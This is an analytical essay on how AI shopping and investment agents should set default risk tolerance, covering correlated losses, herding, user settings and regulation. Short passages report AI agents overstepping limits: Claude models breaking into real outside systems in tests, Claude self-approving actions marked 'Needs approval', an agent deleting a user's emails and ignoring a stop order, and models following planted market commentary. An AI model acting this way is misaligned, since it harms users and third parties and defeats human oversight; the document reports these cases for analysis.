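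The voting rule would also handle a risk setting badly. The researchers sorted participants into two groups with different opinions and multiplied together the shares of each group that agreed with a statement. A statement needed a score of about 0.72, or roughly 85% agreement in both groups. This protects minorities from principles they dislike. But suppose 90% of one group and 40% of the other want agents to refuse any deal with a 10% chance of trouble. The statement would score 0.36 and drop out, as would its opposite, so the developer still wouldn't have the number it needs.

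OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave. They disagreed mostly about political, sexual and graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

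*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) lists the twelve Model Spec principles behind those prompts. They include fairness, objectivity, empathy, expressing uncertainty and avoiding "overstepping", but none is about trading a likely gain against a possible loss. A follow-up brought back 685 of the participants and added 297 new ones from 31 countries. It tested new answers to 140 of the same prompts, so it didn't cover that trade-off either.

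In a much larger study by Anthropic in December 2025, 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries told an AI interviewer what they wanted from AI and what would go against their values. About 27% worried that AI was unreliable and 12% that it was too restricted. These figures are poor estimates of a and b, because unreliability includes invented facts and false citations, which are faults at any level of risk tolerance. Some answers do concern risk capacity. An entrepreneur in Cameroon said, "I can't afford many failures." But the interviewer didn't ask people how much risk they would let an agent take, and only about 2,000 participants came from sub-Saharan Africa.

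The American survey mentioned above included people who don't use AI. It covered respondents' hopes and fears, the government's role, and how much AI they wanted in 14 kinds of work task. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, compared with 43% for independent experts. That is a reason for companies to involve others in choosing a and b, but it doesn't determine which values to use.

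A consultation on risk would need different questions. It could show people an agent that loses $500 on a bad purchase and another that misses several good deals, then ask how many missed deals would be as bad as the one loss. Hitzig and colleagues already had participants rate criteria from −10 to 10, which recorded how much people cared as well as which side they took. The consultation should state the user's savings in each example and vary the wording, since people's choices can change when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses.

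The sample wouldn't have to be huge. With 1,000 randomly chosen people, the sample median of a normally distributed attitude has a standard error of only about 0.04 standard deviations. Reaching the right people is harder. A survey that requires good English will miss many people an agent might serve in Mali or rural Vietnam, and a survey of current users will miss people who stayed away because a mistake would harm them too much.

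Even a well-designed consultation would leave the company with a lot of power. OpenAI adopted some of the changes its participants' answers suggested, postponed others, and set some aside because of principle or feasibility. It also acknowledged disagreements "where no single default will satisfy everyone", and suggested that future work could define several defaults for different perspectives and value systems. Several defaults for risk tolerance would require a way to match users with them, and asking users is likely to work better than going by their country.

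## What changes when one setting governs millions of agents

A user who decides how to deal with an unknown seller decides only for themselves, but a developer who sets the default decides for every user whose agent meets one. That default can suit each of those users and still produce a bad result overall. It can also be wrong for many of them even when the overall result is good.

### A million unknown sellers

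Suppose a million agents each accept an unknown seller's deal. If the sellers are unrelated, about 900,000 users save $100 each and about 100,000 lose $500 each:

900,000 × $100 − 100,000 × $500 = +$40 million

The total hardly varies. Its standard deviation is $180,000, so it will almost certainly fall between $39 million and $41 million.

Now suppose all the shops belong to one company, which will either deliver every order or cheat everyone. There is a 90% chance that users together save $100 million and a 10% chance that they lose $500 million. The average is still $40 million, and each user faces the same odds as before. A user who considered only their own purchase would have no reason to treat the two situations differently.

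Most real situations fall between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between any two users' results, σ is the standard deviation of one user's result ($180 here) and N is the number of users, then

variance of the average result = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding users shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't affect the second. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for the behaviour of AI models and calls the second term a floor.

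| Correlation between users' results | Standard deviation of the total | Number of independent deals that would average out equally well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.18 million | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | $18 million | about 100 |
| 0.1 | $57 million | about 10 |
| 1 | $180 million | 1 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be invisible in a few dozen purchases, but it makes the total about 100 times as variable.

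### A hundred bets

Many people who refuse one good bet would accept a long series of them. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that pays $1,000 or costs $750. Over 100 tosses, the average comes close to $125 per toss (they mistakenly write $250), and the chance of losing money overall is about 7%. They argue that caution makes less sense if agents let people make many more such decisions, and that even cautious people might start to behave more like maximisers of expected utility.

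The economist Paul Samuelson once offered some lunch companions a coin toss that paid $200 or cost $100. One of them refused, but offered to take 100 tosses. Samuelson called this kind of reasoning a fallacy in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). The chance of losing money over 100 tosses is only about 1 in 2,300, but the worst result is a loss of $10,000 instead of $100.

Samuelson's proof works backwards from the last toss. Suppose the colleague would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth the series could lead to. After 99 tosses, they would refuse the last one however the others had gone, so they prefer 99 tosses to 100. By the same reasoning, they prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none. Anyone who maximises expected utility and meets that condition should therefore refuse the whole series.

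The condition is demanding, since a person with logarithmic utility would refuse Samuelson's toss only if they had less than $200. Samuelson accepted that a long series might be worthwhile for someone who would take the single bet once they were richer. The economist Stephen Ross (1999) showed in *Adding Risks* that accepting long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility theory and quite common.

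Loss aversion also makes an agent's choices depend on how it groups deals. An agent that counts losses double scores a single deal from an unknown seller at −10 and refuses it. It scores a package of two unrelated deals at −2 and a package of three at +21, because savings on some purchases offset losses on others. The same agent would refuse every deal if it judged each one alone, but accept them all if it judged a year's shopping together. Judging them together seems more sensible for a user who mainly cares about their year-end bank balance and can survive a few early losses.

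### When pooling helps the user

Samuelson pointed out that an insurer doesn't become safer just by covering more ships, since the most it can lose also grows. Insurance works because many people share the risks. The unknown seller's deal is an example of the difference between adding risks and sharing them.

| Arrangement | Average result per person | Chance of losing money | Worst result per person |
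|---|---|---|---|
| One person takes one deal | +$40 | 10% | −$500 |
| One person takes 100 deals | +$4,000 | 2% | −$50,000 |
| 100 people take one deal each and share the results equally | +$40 | 2% | −$500 |

A million people who use the same agent don't share their gains and losses unless someone moves money between them. Each has one deal and a 10% chance of losing $500. In the developer's statistics, the $40 million net gain is an excellent average of $40 per user, but no one receives the total, and the 100,000 users who lose money get nothing from the other users' savings.

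A developer could change that by taking $60 from each of the 900,000 users who saved $100. This would raise $54 million, enough to pay $540 to each of the 100,000 who lost $500. Everyone would end up $40 ahead, including the user with $600, who should refuse the deal without this pooling. In practice, the developer might charge a fee and refund failed purchases, though it would have to handle false claims. The scheme fails if one company cheats everyone, because there would be no savings to fund the refunds.

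### Acting for one user or for all of them

The moral proxy problem, as Thoma (2022) calls it in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, is whether an artificial agent should stand in for the individual who would otherwise have made the choice or for the designer or regulator who controls many such choices at once.

In Thoma's main example, an automated rescue centre can send its team to only one of two accidents. The team will certainly save one person at Accident 1, but has an even chance of saving three people or nobody at Accident 2. Choosing Accident 2 saves more people on average (1.5), but Thoma thinks a human coordinator could reasonably choose Accident 1. If a designer's software will face this choice 100 times, always choosing Accident 1 saves 100 people, while always choosing Accident 2 saves 150 on average, with about a 1 in 2,300 chance of saving fewer than 100. The cautious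 policy therefore looks unreasonable from the designer's position.

In another example, a self-driving car has a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian if it stays in its lane and a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car if it changes lanes. Many drivers would stay in the lane to rule out killing two people. But over 100,000 such situations, staying would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200.

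Thoma concludes that an agent acting for individuals must be able to be cautious, whereas one acting for a designer should be risk neutral. The designer can't persuade cautious users to accept risk neutrality by appealing to the benefits of coordination, because the cases are independent and no one's odds improve when other people's agents become risk neutral.

If agents follow each user's caution, the total outcome is almost certainly worse. If they follow the designer's view, companies or governments gain control over choices that people used to make for themselves, and users live with the results of gambles they would have refused. Thoma also sees a problem with assigning blame, since it seems unfair to hold designers responsible for deaths that result from many users' cautious settings, or to hold users responsible for a gamble that makes sense only across thousands of cases.

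The rescue example supports the designer's view more strongly than the shopping example does. Suppose four people will need rescuing, one at Accident 1 and three at Accident 2, and none of them knows in advance which accident they will be in. Each has a 25% chance of rescue if the team always goes to Accident 1 and a 37.5% chance if it always goes to Accident 2. Even a very cautious person prefers the higher chance of living, so each of them would choose the policy that saves the most lives on average.

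The unknown seller's deal is different because the user can safely keep their money instead. A cautious user may prefer to do so, and the other 999,999 deals give them no reason to change their mind. The aggregate argument for risk neutrality is therefore strong when users share the gains or each makes many small decisions, but weak for a single purchase that could cost someone much of their savings.

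Thoma's calculations also assume that the cases are independent. When one fraud can hit everyone, the designer's position becomes a reason for extra caution, because a $500 million loss could empty a refund fund and harm businesses that never dealt with the seller.

### When agents make the same choices

Users' results can be correlated because their agents make decisions in similar ways, even if they deal with different sellers. Ross, So and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared the remainder. The remainder was correlated across models, more strongly among the more capable ones. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging over more models could reduce the variance only to about half that of a single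 model. The trend with capability rests on 21 pairs drawn from seven models, so it is less certain than the statistics suggest.

Agreement can be useful. In the team's simulated markets, prices followed true values more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when every model read commentary claiming the stated value was 25% to 30% too high, pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline. The commentary also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured how readily they follow bad instructions, which is a realistic danger for agents that read web pages.

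A shared algorithm can do harm even when it is accurate and nothing unusual happens. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. A shared ranking can be so much better than either firm's own recruiters that each firm should use it whatever the other does. But if both use it, the firm that hires second must take the next name on the same list, without a fresh look at the candidates. The firms can end up with worse hires than if both had relied on their recruiters.

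Every employer that uses the ranking may also turn down the same good applicant. A million shopping agents could likewise reject an honest new shop for the same mistaken reason. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), however, suggests that monoculture doesn't pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it covers.

Financial authorities are preparing for herding, though their statements so far are mostly warnings. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her speech *Agents of change* (2026) that agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility in times of stress. She raised the possibility of kill switches that would stop trading across a market, but added that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. The Bank is also helping to run BIS's *Project Logos*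 (2026), in which central banks observe language models managing portfolios in a simulated market. The European Central Bank has found that firms that share AI providers can face the same risks even when they use the technology for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*.

Cautious settings can cause herding too. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated investment agents serving many clients. Half of the agents reduced their clients' holdings when markets became volatile, and 30% halved them after a loss of more than 15%. Each rule is sensible for one client, but when prices fall, the agents sell together and push prices down further. With agents managing 5% of the market, their trading lowered prices by at least 1.4% in the worst 1% of five-day periods. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing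 10%, the market fell 8.6 percentage points further. A real precedent is October 1987, when funds managing $60 billion to $90 billion followed formulas that sold as prices fell.

### Do bold agents force cautious people to keep up?

Clatterbuck and colleagues worry that bold agents will push cautious people into taking more risk. They compare this to Chicago traffic, which sometimes moves 20 miles an hour over the speed limit, so careful drivers have to speed because driving much slower would be dangerous. In LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), Thoma notes that someone choosing for all cars can ask which driving styles are safest together, instead of taking the other cars' behaviour as given, as someone choosing for one car must.

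The worry is justified when people compete for something scarce. Suppose a tenant wants to view a flat tomorrow before paying a deposit, and ten other people want the same flat. If each rival's agent has a 10% chance of paying today without a viewing, the flat will still be available tomorrow about 35% of the time. If each has a 50% chance, that falls to about one time in 1,000. The cautious tenant then has to pay deposits on flats without seeing them or keep losing them.

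The argument is much less convincing when the risk is buying from an unknown seller. If stock is plentiful, a bold buyer's purchase doesn't stop a cautious user from buying at their usual shop for the usual price. Bold buyers may even help cautious ones by finding out which new shops deliver.

Agents can also push one another towards caution. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) describes simulated financial systems in which defensive behaviour by language models can become self-reinforcing. When Rong and colleagues had six models play poker together, the most cautious one became even more cautious. Neither experiment involved people, so the claim is plausible but largely untested for flats and concert tickets.

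### Would deliberate variety help?

A developer could try to limit shared losses by making its agents differ, but the benefit depends on how they differ. Suppose one company is behind all the unknown shops, and the developer gives a random half of users a cautious setting that refuses the deal. This only halves the number of purchases, so the largest possible loss falls from $500 million to $250 million and the average gain falls from $40 million to $20 million.

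Spreading the purchases among sellers works better. If a million agents divide their orders equally among ten unrelated sellers with the same odds, each user still has a 90% chance of saving $100, and the average total is still $40 million. The chance of an overall loss rises from 10% to 26%, because it takes only two failed sellers to cause one. But the chance of losing more than $100 million falls from 10% to about 1.3%, and users would lose $500 million only if all ten sellers failed. With 100 sellers, the chance of any overall loss is about 2%. Spreading purchases costs users nothing as long as the sellers are equally good.

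Kohli tested three changes to investment agents together: varying the points at which they sell, spreading their sales over several days, and limiting their combined share of trading. The combination reduced the measure of extreme falls by 63%, with no measurable cost to clients. Spreading clients among more AI providers made almost no difference to market-wide selling, but it limited the damage from a failure at one provider. A false signal that reached only the largest provider's agents lowered prices by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of clients, and by 0.19% when ten providers had equal shares.

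"No measurable cost" refers to an average weighted by clients' wealth, which can hide losses to particular people. Clients whose agents sell late in a crash may get worse prices than those whose agents sell early. The developer could draw lots for the order each time, so that the same people don't always sell last. Thoma describes a similar intuition that if one of two people must suffer a harm, tossing a coin seems fairer than choosing one, although the expected harm is the same.

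Assigning different default risk tolerances at random is harder to defend. If tolerance follows a normal distribution, a single default at the median is on average 0.80 standard deviations from users' own attitudes. Giving a random half of users a default half a standard deviation above the median, and the rest a default equally far below it, raises that average to 0.90. Two users with the same attitude and savings could also get different agents by chance, and one who lost $500 could fairly object. Matching agents to users' own attitudes would produce more variety than random assignment and serve people better.

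Varying agents' risk tolerance does not protect against a factual mistake they all share. If every agent estimates a 1% chance of trouble from a fraudulent shop, even the cautious ones will buy from it. Having agents check sellers in different ways, such as against separate fraud records, would do more to prevent this. Switching some agents to another company's model might help less, if capable models tend to make the same mistakes.

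## Setting the permitted range and letting users change the default

For users to get agents that suit them, the developer has to let them change the default and decide how much they can change it. The developer could leave everything to each user's attitude to risk, or give everyone the same fixed agent. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe seven arrangements, which the table lists from the least developer control to the most.

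| Arrangement | What the developer must know | Whose attitude loses out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure deference | Each user's attitude in every kind of task | No user's | Gives reckless users reckless agents |
| Deference with guardrails | The same, plus which attitudes are unreasonable | Users beyond the limits | The limits are in the wrong place |
| Partly adjustable default | A good starting point and some evidence about each user | Users far from the default | The agent never reaches unusual users |
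| Settings based on demographics | Average attitudes of groups | Anyone unlike their group | Stereotypes people for little benefit |
| Menu of fixed settings | How each setting performs | Users between or beyond the options | People choose badly or never choose |
| Settings fixed by context | The stakes and dangers of each kind of task | Users who would weigh them differently | The agent misjudges the context |
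| One fixed profile | One attitude it can defend | Almost everyone | The same error in every task |

Pure deference is the hardest to build, because the agent has to predict what its user would do in every situation. Guardrails limit recklessness by ruling out some attitudes to risk as unreasonable. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine an investment assistant that puts everything into lottery tickets or fashionable cryptocurrencies, which would very probably lose all the client's money but has a minuscule chance of winning billions. Few people would defend offering that setting, but it is much harder to say how much risk is reasonable. Clatterbuck and colleagues give no general rule and argue that the limit depends on the stakes and the kind of task.

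With a partly adjustable default, the agent moves only some of the way towards its user:

setting = default + k × (estimate of the user's attitude − default)

Moving the agent only part of the way from the default to the user's estimated risk attitude may at first be the best way to defer to the user, even though it looks like a refusal to do so. Suppose the default is the average attitude and the estimate is a new user's self-rating. Setting k, the fraction of the way moved, to 0.61, the reliability of such ratings, just allows for their error. If k is still 0.61 after a year of consistent decisions, the developer is overriding the user.

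A menu with very few options can suit most people. With a single default at the mean, about 62% of people would have an agent whose risk tolerance is more than half a standard deviation from their own. If the developer added settings one standard deviation below and above the mean, and everyone picked the nearest of the three, that share would fall to 13%. With a separate default for each of 76 countries instead, it would be 60%.

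Settings based on context need no information about the user, so they work from the first day. An investment agent might become more cautious as the sums grow, and always be more cautious than an agent that books restaurants. But these settings don't account for differences between users, such as whether a $60 purchase may be trivial or equal to a week's food.

Developers should probably combine these arrangements. A short menu with tighter limits on dangerous tasks would avoid most of the failures in the table. Limits on particular actions are also easier to justify than limits on someone's general attitude to risk. A very bold attitude to restaurant bookings hurts hardly anyone. Even a cautious attitude can put people in danger, as in Clatterbuck and colleagues' example of a passenger who is desperate not to be late, whose self-driving car drives 30 miles an hour over the speed limit because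 that gives the best chance of arriving on time.

### Risks that fall on other people

Suppose an agent can save its user $100 by hiring an uninsured mover, who will also carry a flatmate's $500 television and has a 10% chance of breaking it. The user gains $100 and the flatmate loses $50 on average, so their combined expected gain is $50. An agent that maximised the combined gain would hire the mover.

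The flatmate has a good objection, since they would bear all the risk, get none of the saving and have no say. The user's willingness to take a 10% chance of losing their own $500 doesn't entitle them to take that chance with someone else's money.

If the user promises to replace a broken television, the average gain is still $50, but the user is now the one who might end up $400 worse off, so it is reasonable for the agent to follow the user's own attitude to risk. This works only if the user has $500 to spare and money can compensate for the loss. If an agent sends a colleague's medical records to the wrong person, the user can't undo that by paying.

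A ban on all risks to third parties would go too far, because every car journey puts pedestrians at some risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic can meet this condition, because most people benefit from it and are sometimes pedestrians themselves, whereas the flatmate gets nothing in return for the risk.

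An agent could expose others to the small risks people ordinarily accept from one another, such as a mistake in an email, and refuse to take larger ones unless the people affected agree. No user setting should change that limit. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude models had acted recklessly when they broke into real outside systems during security tests, because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real.

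### Losses that users cannot bear or undo

When only the user can lose, the case for a fixed limit is weaker, but their risk capacity still matters. A developer could stop an agent from risking more than its user can afford to lose. The limit should cover all open orders together. Otherwise a user with $1,000 and a limit of $500 per purchase could lose everything on two bad orders in the same week.

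The developer often won't know what a user can afford, but it can ask how much they could lose this month without missing a bill. That question is probably easier to answer than one about attitudes to risk.

Users should be able to lift this limit. The user who has $600 and will lose their home unless they have $650 by Friday has good reason to accept the unknown seller's deal, even though they can't afford to lose $500. A warning and a deliberate confirmation would protect most people while still letting this user accept the deal.

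Some losses are small but permanent. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that irreversible tasks, such as making a trade, deleting a database or sending an email, need stricter controls than reversible ones, such as drafting an email.

Limited evidence suggests that users agree. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. They trusted the agent least with emailing a professor (3.10 out of 5) and felt most strongly that it should ask first on that task (4.65 out of 5), although the stakes were only moderate. They reacted less strongly when the agent checked which version of an assignment to submit, although the stakes were higher. Some regretted letting the agent act without a preview even when they rated the result a success.

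Sending the email was both irreversible and visible to someone else, so the study can't show which of these mattered more. Twenty students at one university are also a poor guide to what everyone wants.

A developer can often make an action reversible instead of forbidding it. An agent could move files to a bin for 30 days and hold emails for a few minutes before sending them. Users could then safely choose a bolder setting for both tasks.

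### What developers owe their users

Manufacturers have a duty to take reasonable care that their products don't cause foreseeable injuries. Clatterbuck and colleagues extend this duty to an agent's risk attitude and distinguish negligence from recklessness. A driver who never has the brakes checked is negligent, and one who knows they are faulty and drives anyway is reckless. On this view, a developer is negligent if it releases a risk-tolerant setting without testing it, and reckless if it takes no precautions when its tests show that the setting regularly costs people their rent money.

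Users who choose a setting after seeing how it performs take on some of the responsibility. Clatterbuck and colleagues think the duty of care may still sometimes require a developer to withhold unreasonable settings, though they accept that this paternalism is controversial.

Asking users to approve an agent's action transfers much less responsibility to them than it seems to. A user who has three seconds to approve a purchase, with no information about the seller, hasn't really accepted the risk. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian after warning its safety driver 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that the driver believed was on. Investigators named the driver's distraction by a phone as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors charged only the driver. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that AI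 developers may likewise be tempted to avoid liability by asking for approval at the last second.

The law on agents is unsettled. A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a refund that its chatbot had wrongly promised, but a Chevrolet dealership did not have to sell a new car for $1 after a customer tricked its chatbot into offering one. Clatterbuck and colleagues expect inconsistent rulings for some time, so a developer can't simply copy its limits from the law.

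There is much less reason to limit how cautious an agent can be. Refusing a deal rarely hurts anyone except the user, who can change the setting. The exceptions are tasks where doing nothing is dangerous, such as renewing a prescription or paying the rent. For ordinary shopping, it would be enough to tell very cautious users what they are missing, for instance by listing the deals the agent turned down last month.

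### Most people keep the default

Users often leave a setting alone even when they can change it. Some of the best evidence concerns a setting for financial risk. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied a large American company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its retirement plan in April 1998. Unless employees objected, the company put 3% of their pay into a money market fund, which is very safe but usually grows slowly.

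After 3 to 15 months in their jobs, 86% of the new employees were in the plan, compared with 37% of people hired a year earlier, who had needed to sign up. Of all the new employees, 61% had kept both the 3% rate and the default fund, compared with only about 1% of earlier employees who had that combination. New members put 80% of their contributions into the money market fund and 16% into shares, while earlier employees put roughly 70% into shares.

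Some of the difference may reflect who joined, since many new members would not have signed up by themselves and may have been more cautious than those who did. But Madrian and Shea estimate that about 12% of the new employees would have joined anyway and chosen a different contribution rate. They attribute the effect partly to inertia and partly to employees treating the default as the company's advice.

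The average effect is smaller across many kinds of decision. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 data sets with 73,675 participants. In yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who took it by about 27 percentage points on average, but the results varied widely. Defaults clearly worked in 46 of the data sets, had no clear effect in ten and backfired in two.

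Defaults had stronger effects in consumer decisions, and when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. These conditions probably all hold for a shopping agent from a well-known AI company, so its default is likely to have a strong effect.

Users may keep a default that is too cautious longer than one that is too bold, because losing $500 gives them an obvious reason to look for the risk setting, while missing a deal they never saw doesn't.

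Offering a choice of settings helps only the users who choose one. Suppose 61% of users keep the default, as in the company Madrian and Shea studied, and the rest pick whichever of three settings is closest to their own risk tolerance. If risk tolerance is distributed the same way among people who keep the default as among all users, about 43% of users end up with a setting more than half a standard deviation from their own tolerance, compared with 13% if everyone chose.

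### Who keeps it

In Madrian and Shea's data, 74% of new employees earning less than $20,000 kept the default rate and fund, compared with 30% of those earning $70,000 to $79,000. Younger employees were also more likely than older ones to keep both.

An experiment points the same way. In *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?*, Mrkva, Posner and colleagues (2021) asked 825 people to make five financial decisions that each had a mathematically correct answer, such as which credit card debt to pay off first. The researchers preselected the right answer, a wrong one or nothing. These defaults affected people in the lower half by income, education and occupation over 2.2 times as much as those in the upper half. Differences in numeracy and financial knowledge accounted for most of that gap.

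Participants underestimated the effect of the default. They expected to answer correctly 65% of the time with a good default and 64% with a bad one, but they actually did so 78% and 62% of the time. Users are therefore unlikely to notice how much an agent's default influences them.

Evidence from a real market also suggests that poorer people lose more when they have to act. *Bad choice design can be particularly harmful for less educated individuals* (LSE Business Review, 2018) describes customers who received letters about a subscription scheme run by the firm Suntasia. Only 36.8% of customers who had to act to cancel did so, and this approach was less effective at protecting people in poorer neighbourhoods. However, Mrkva and colleagues cite a theorist who predicted that poorer people would be less affected by defaults, and mixed results for other kinds of nudge.

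Experience with agents may matter too. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users give it more freedom. Experienced users may have learned to trust it, or people who never trusted it may have stopped using it.

A default therefore matters most to people with little money, who are least able to recover from its mistakes. This strengthens the case for a cautious default. In the earlier example, bold errors did six times as much harm as cautious ones to the poorest third of users, and the best default was at the 27th percentile. If 74% of that third and 30% of everyone else keep the default, the best default for those who keep it is at about the 21st percentile.

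### Asking every user to choose

A developer could avoid much of this by requiring every user to pick a setting. The experiment by Mrkva and colleagues gives a rough idea of the effect. Participants chose correctly 71% of the time with nothing preselected, compared with 62% with a bad default and 78% with a good one. Asking is therefore safer if the developer doesn't know what suits its users. No single risk tolerance is right for every user, so asking is more attractive here than it was for the credit card questions.

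But users who are asked during set-up haven't yet seen the agent do anything. People also tend to be bolder with imaginary money than with real money, as Holt and Laury found. And if users can skip the question, many will. Madrian and Shea note that people put off complicated decisions, which may be why so few employees joined the retirement plan when they had to choose a contribution rate and funds themselves.

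Defaults influence people more when they have less time to decide. *The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments and a meta-analysis in which preselecting the desired option had a trivial effect or no effect when people had more time. A user setting up an agent is probably in a hurry to try it.

It seems better to start with an agent that asks before acting, and to raise the question of changing that default when the first real case comes up. The agent could show the user the unknown seller's offer, explain the 10% chance of losing $500, and ask what to do both this time and with similar offers. The user would then decide about real money, knowing the odds. A user who ignored the question would keep an agent that asks before acting.

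### Settings in current products

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users control an agent's permissions. They also tried five commercial products in May and June 2026.

| Product | What users could choose | Gap in their control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Under "Needs approval", Claude sometimes approved an action itself |
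| Claude Cowork | Whether to grant access, for example to a folder | No way in the app to withdraw access from an old session |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Whether to approve each action | No way to approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing for its remote browser | It could open Gmail without the permission that chat mode needed |
| Codex | Approving actions, or letting a model review them | Model review applied to every tool in a session or to none |

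These products mostly made users choose between constant interruptions and automatic approval that they could barely control, though some of the products may have changed since. Twelve of the 21 research proposals tried to reduce the work of setting permissions, but only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission afterwards.

Anthropic has since moved Claude Code further towards automatic approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a setting in which a model reviews the agent's actions. Users had been rejecting only 3% of individual permission requests, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The low rejection rate could mean that most requests were harmless or that few people read them. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do object when a request seems worth their attention.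 Users might answer more carefully if the agent asked less often and about whole plans.

All of these settings control which actions an agent may take without asking, which is only part of its risk tolerance. A user who lets an agent buy things hasn't told it whether a 10% chance of losing $500 is acceptable. Even OpenAI's dots, which need approval for every purchase, must choose which shops to suggest.

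The companies' published principles are more general. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, reorganised in October 2026, models should serve what people value within firm limits set by OpenAI, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value. This resembles deference with guardrails. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets firm rules for some high-stakes cases and otherwise explains the reasons for Claude's conduct. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight. This priority addresses the risk of humans losing control of AI, and an agent could follow it while taking either large or small risks with its user's money.

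### When users write the rules

Letting people set rules in advance could respect their attitudes without constant questions. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, using the experiment mentioned earlier with 113 Americans who did not work in software. Their simulated day with an agent had 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

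One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that a model had referred to them, which included all seven that went too far. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model refers some actions | Rules written by users |
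|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about those actions | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Approval rate for the lounge pass when asked | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

The group with its own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference from the group asked to approve every action was statistically reliable, but the difference from the model-review group was not. Of the 140 rules participants wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and ten were "allow", so the rules settled little in advance. Participants then approved most of what the agent asked about, and they had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. They felt about as much in control as the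 other groups did.

The experiment doesn't explain why people who wrote rules approved more. Writing the rules may have made people feel protected already. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules, so the comparison was not fully random. Nobody's money was at stake, and some participants may have been glad to have the lounge pass, in which case approving it was no mistake.

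Yan's results weaken the case for deferring entirely to users. When they could state a general attitude, most participants postponed the decision. A rule with numbers might work better, such as letting the agent spend up to $50 with a new shop if a refund is guaranteed. The participants couldn't write one because their rules covered whole categories of action.

Clear rules also need reliable enforcement. Yan built software that uses a language model to sort an agent's tools into categories and then applies the user's rules. In simulations, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered. Yan also describes a safety researcher who relied on an instruction alone, telling an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting emails from the researcher's real inbox and carried on when told to stop. A limit that protects third parties should therefore not depend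 only on the agent following instructions.

### Lessons from financial regulation

Financial regulators have faced similar problems for decades. Under the European Union's MiFID II directive, which has applied since 2018, a firm that gives personal investment advice or manages a client's portfolio must find out the client's risk tolerance and, separately, their ability to bear losses. Its recommendations have to suit both. In practice, the smaller figure decides:

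largest acceptable loss = the smaller of the loss the client is willing to risk and the loss they can bear

Suppose the user with $600 picks the boldest setting but could lose only $150 without missing a bill. Under this rule, an agent wouldn't choose the unknown seller on its own initiative. It also wouldn't do so for a user with $10,000 who never wants to risk more than $100. The agent should explain the two refusals differently, because the first user can't afford the possible loss and the second doesn't want to risk it.

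When a client asks a firm to carry out an order for a simple product, the European rules usually let the firm proceed without checking whether the product suits the client. A similar distinction would work for agents. An agent that picks the shop itself should respect both the user's risk tolerance and their capacity to bear losses. If the user names the shop and says to buy, the agent should warn them and then make the purchase, unless someone else would bear the loss.

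American rules for default retirement funds take another approach, because they cover people who haven't told their employer how to invest their savings. Since 2007, employers have had some legal protection if they put these savings into certain kinds of fund, including ones that move from shares to bonds as retirement approaches. The fund's mix can depend on the saver's age alone, regardless of their risk tolerance. Employers must tell people about the default and let them move their money out.

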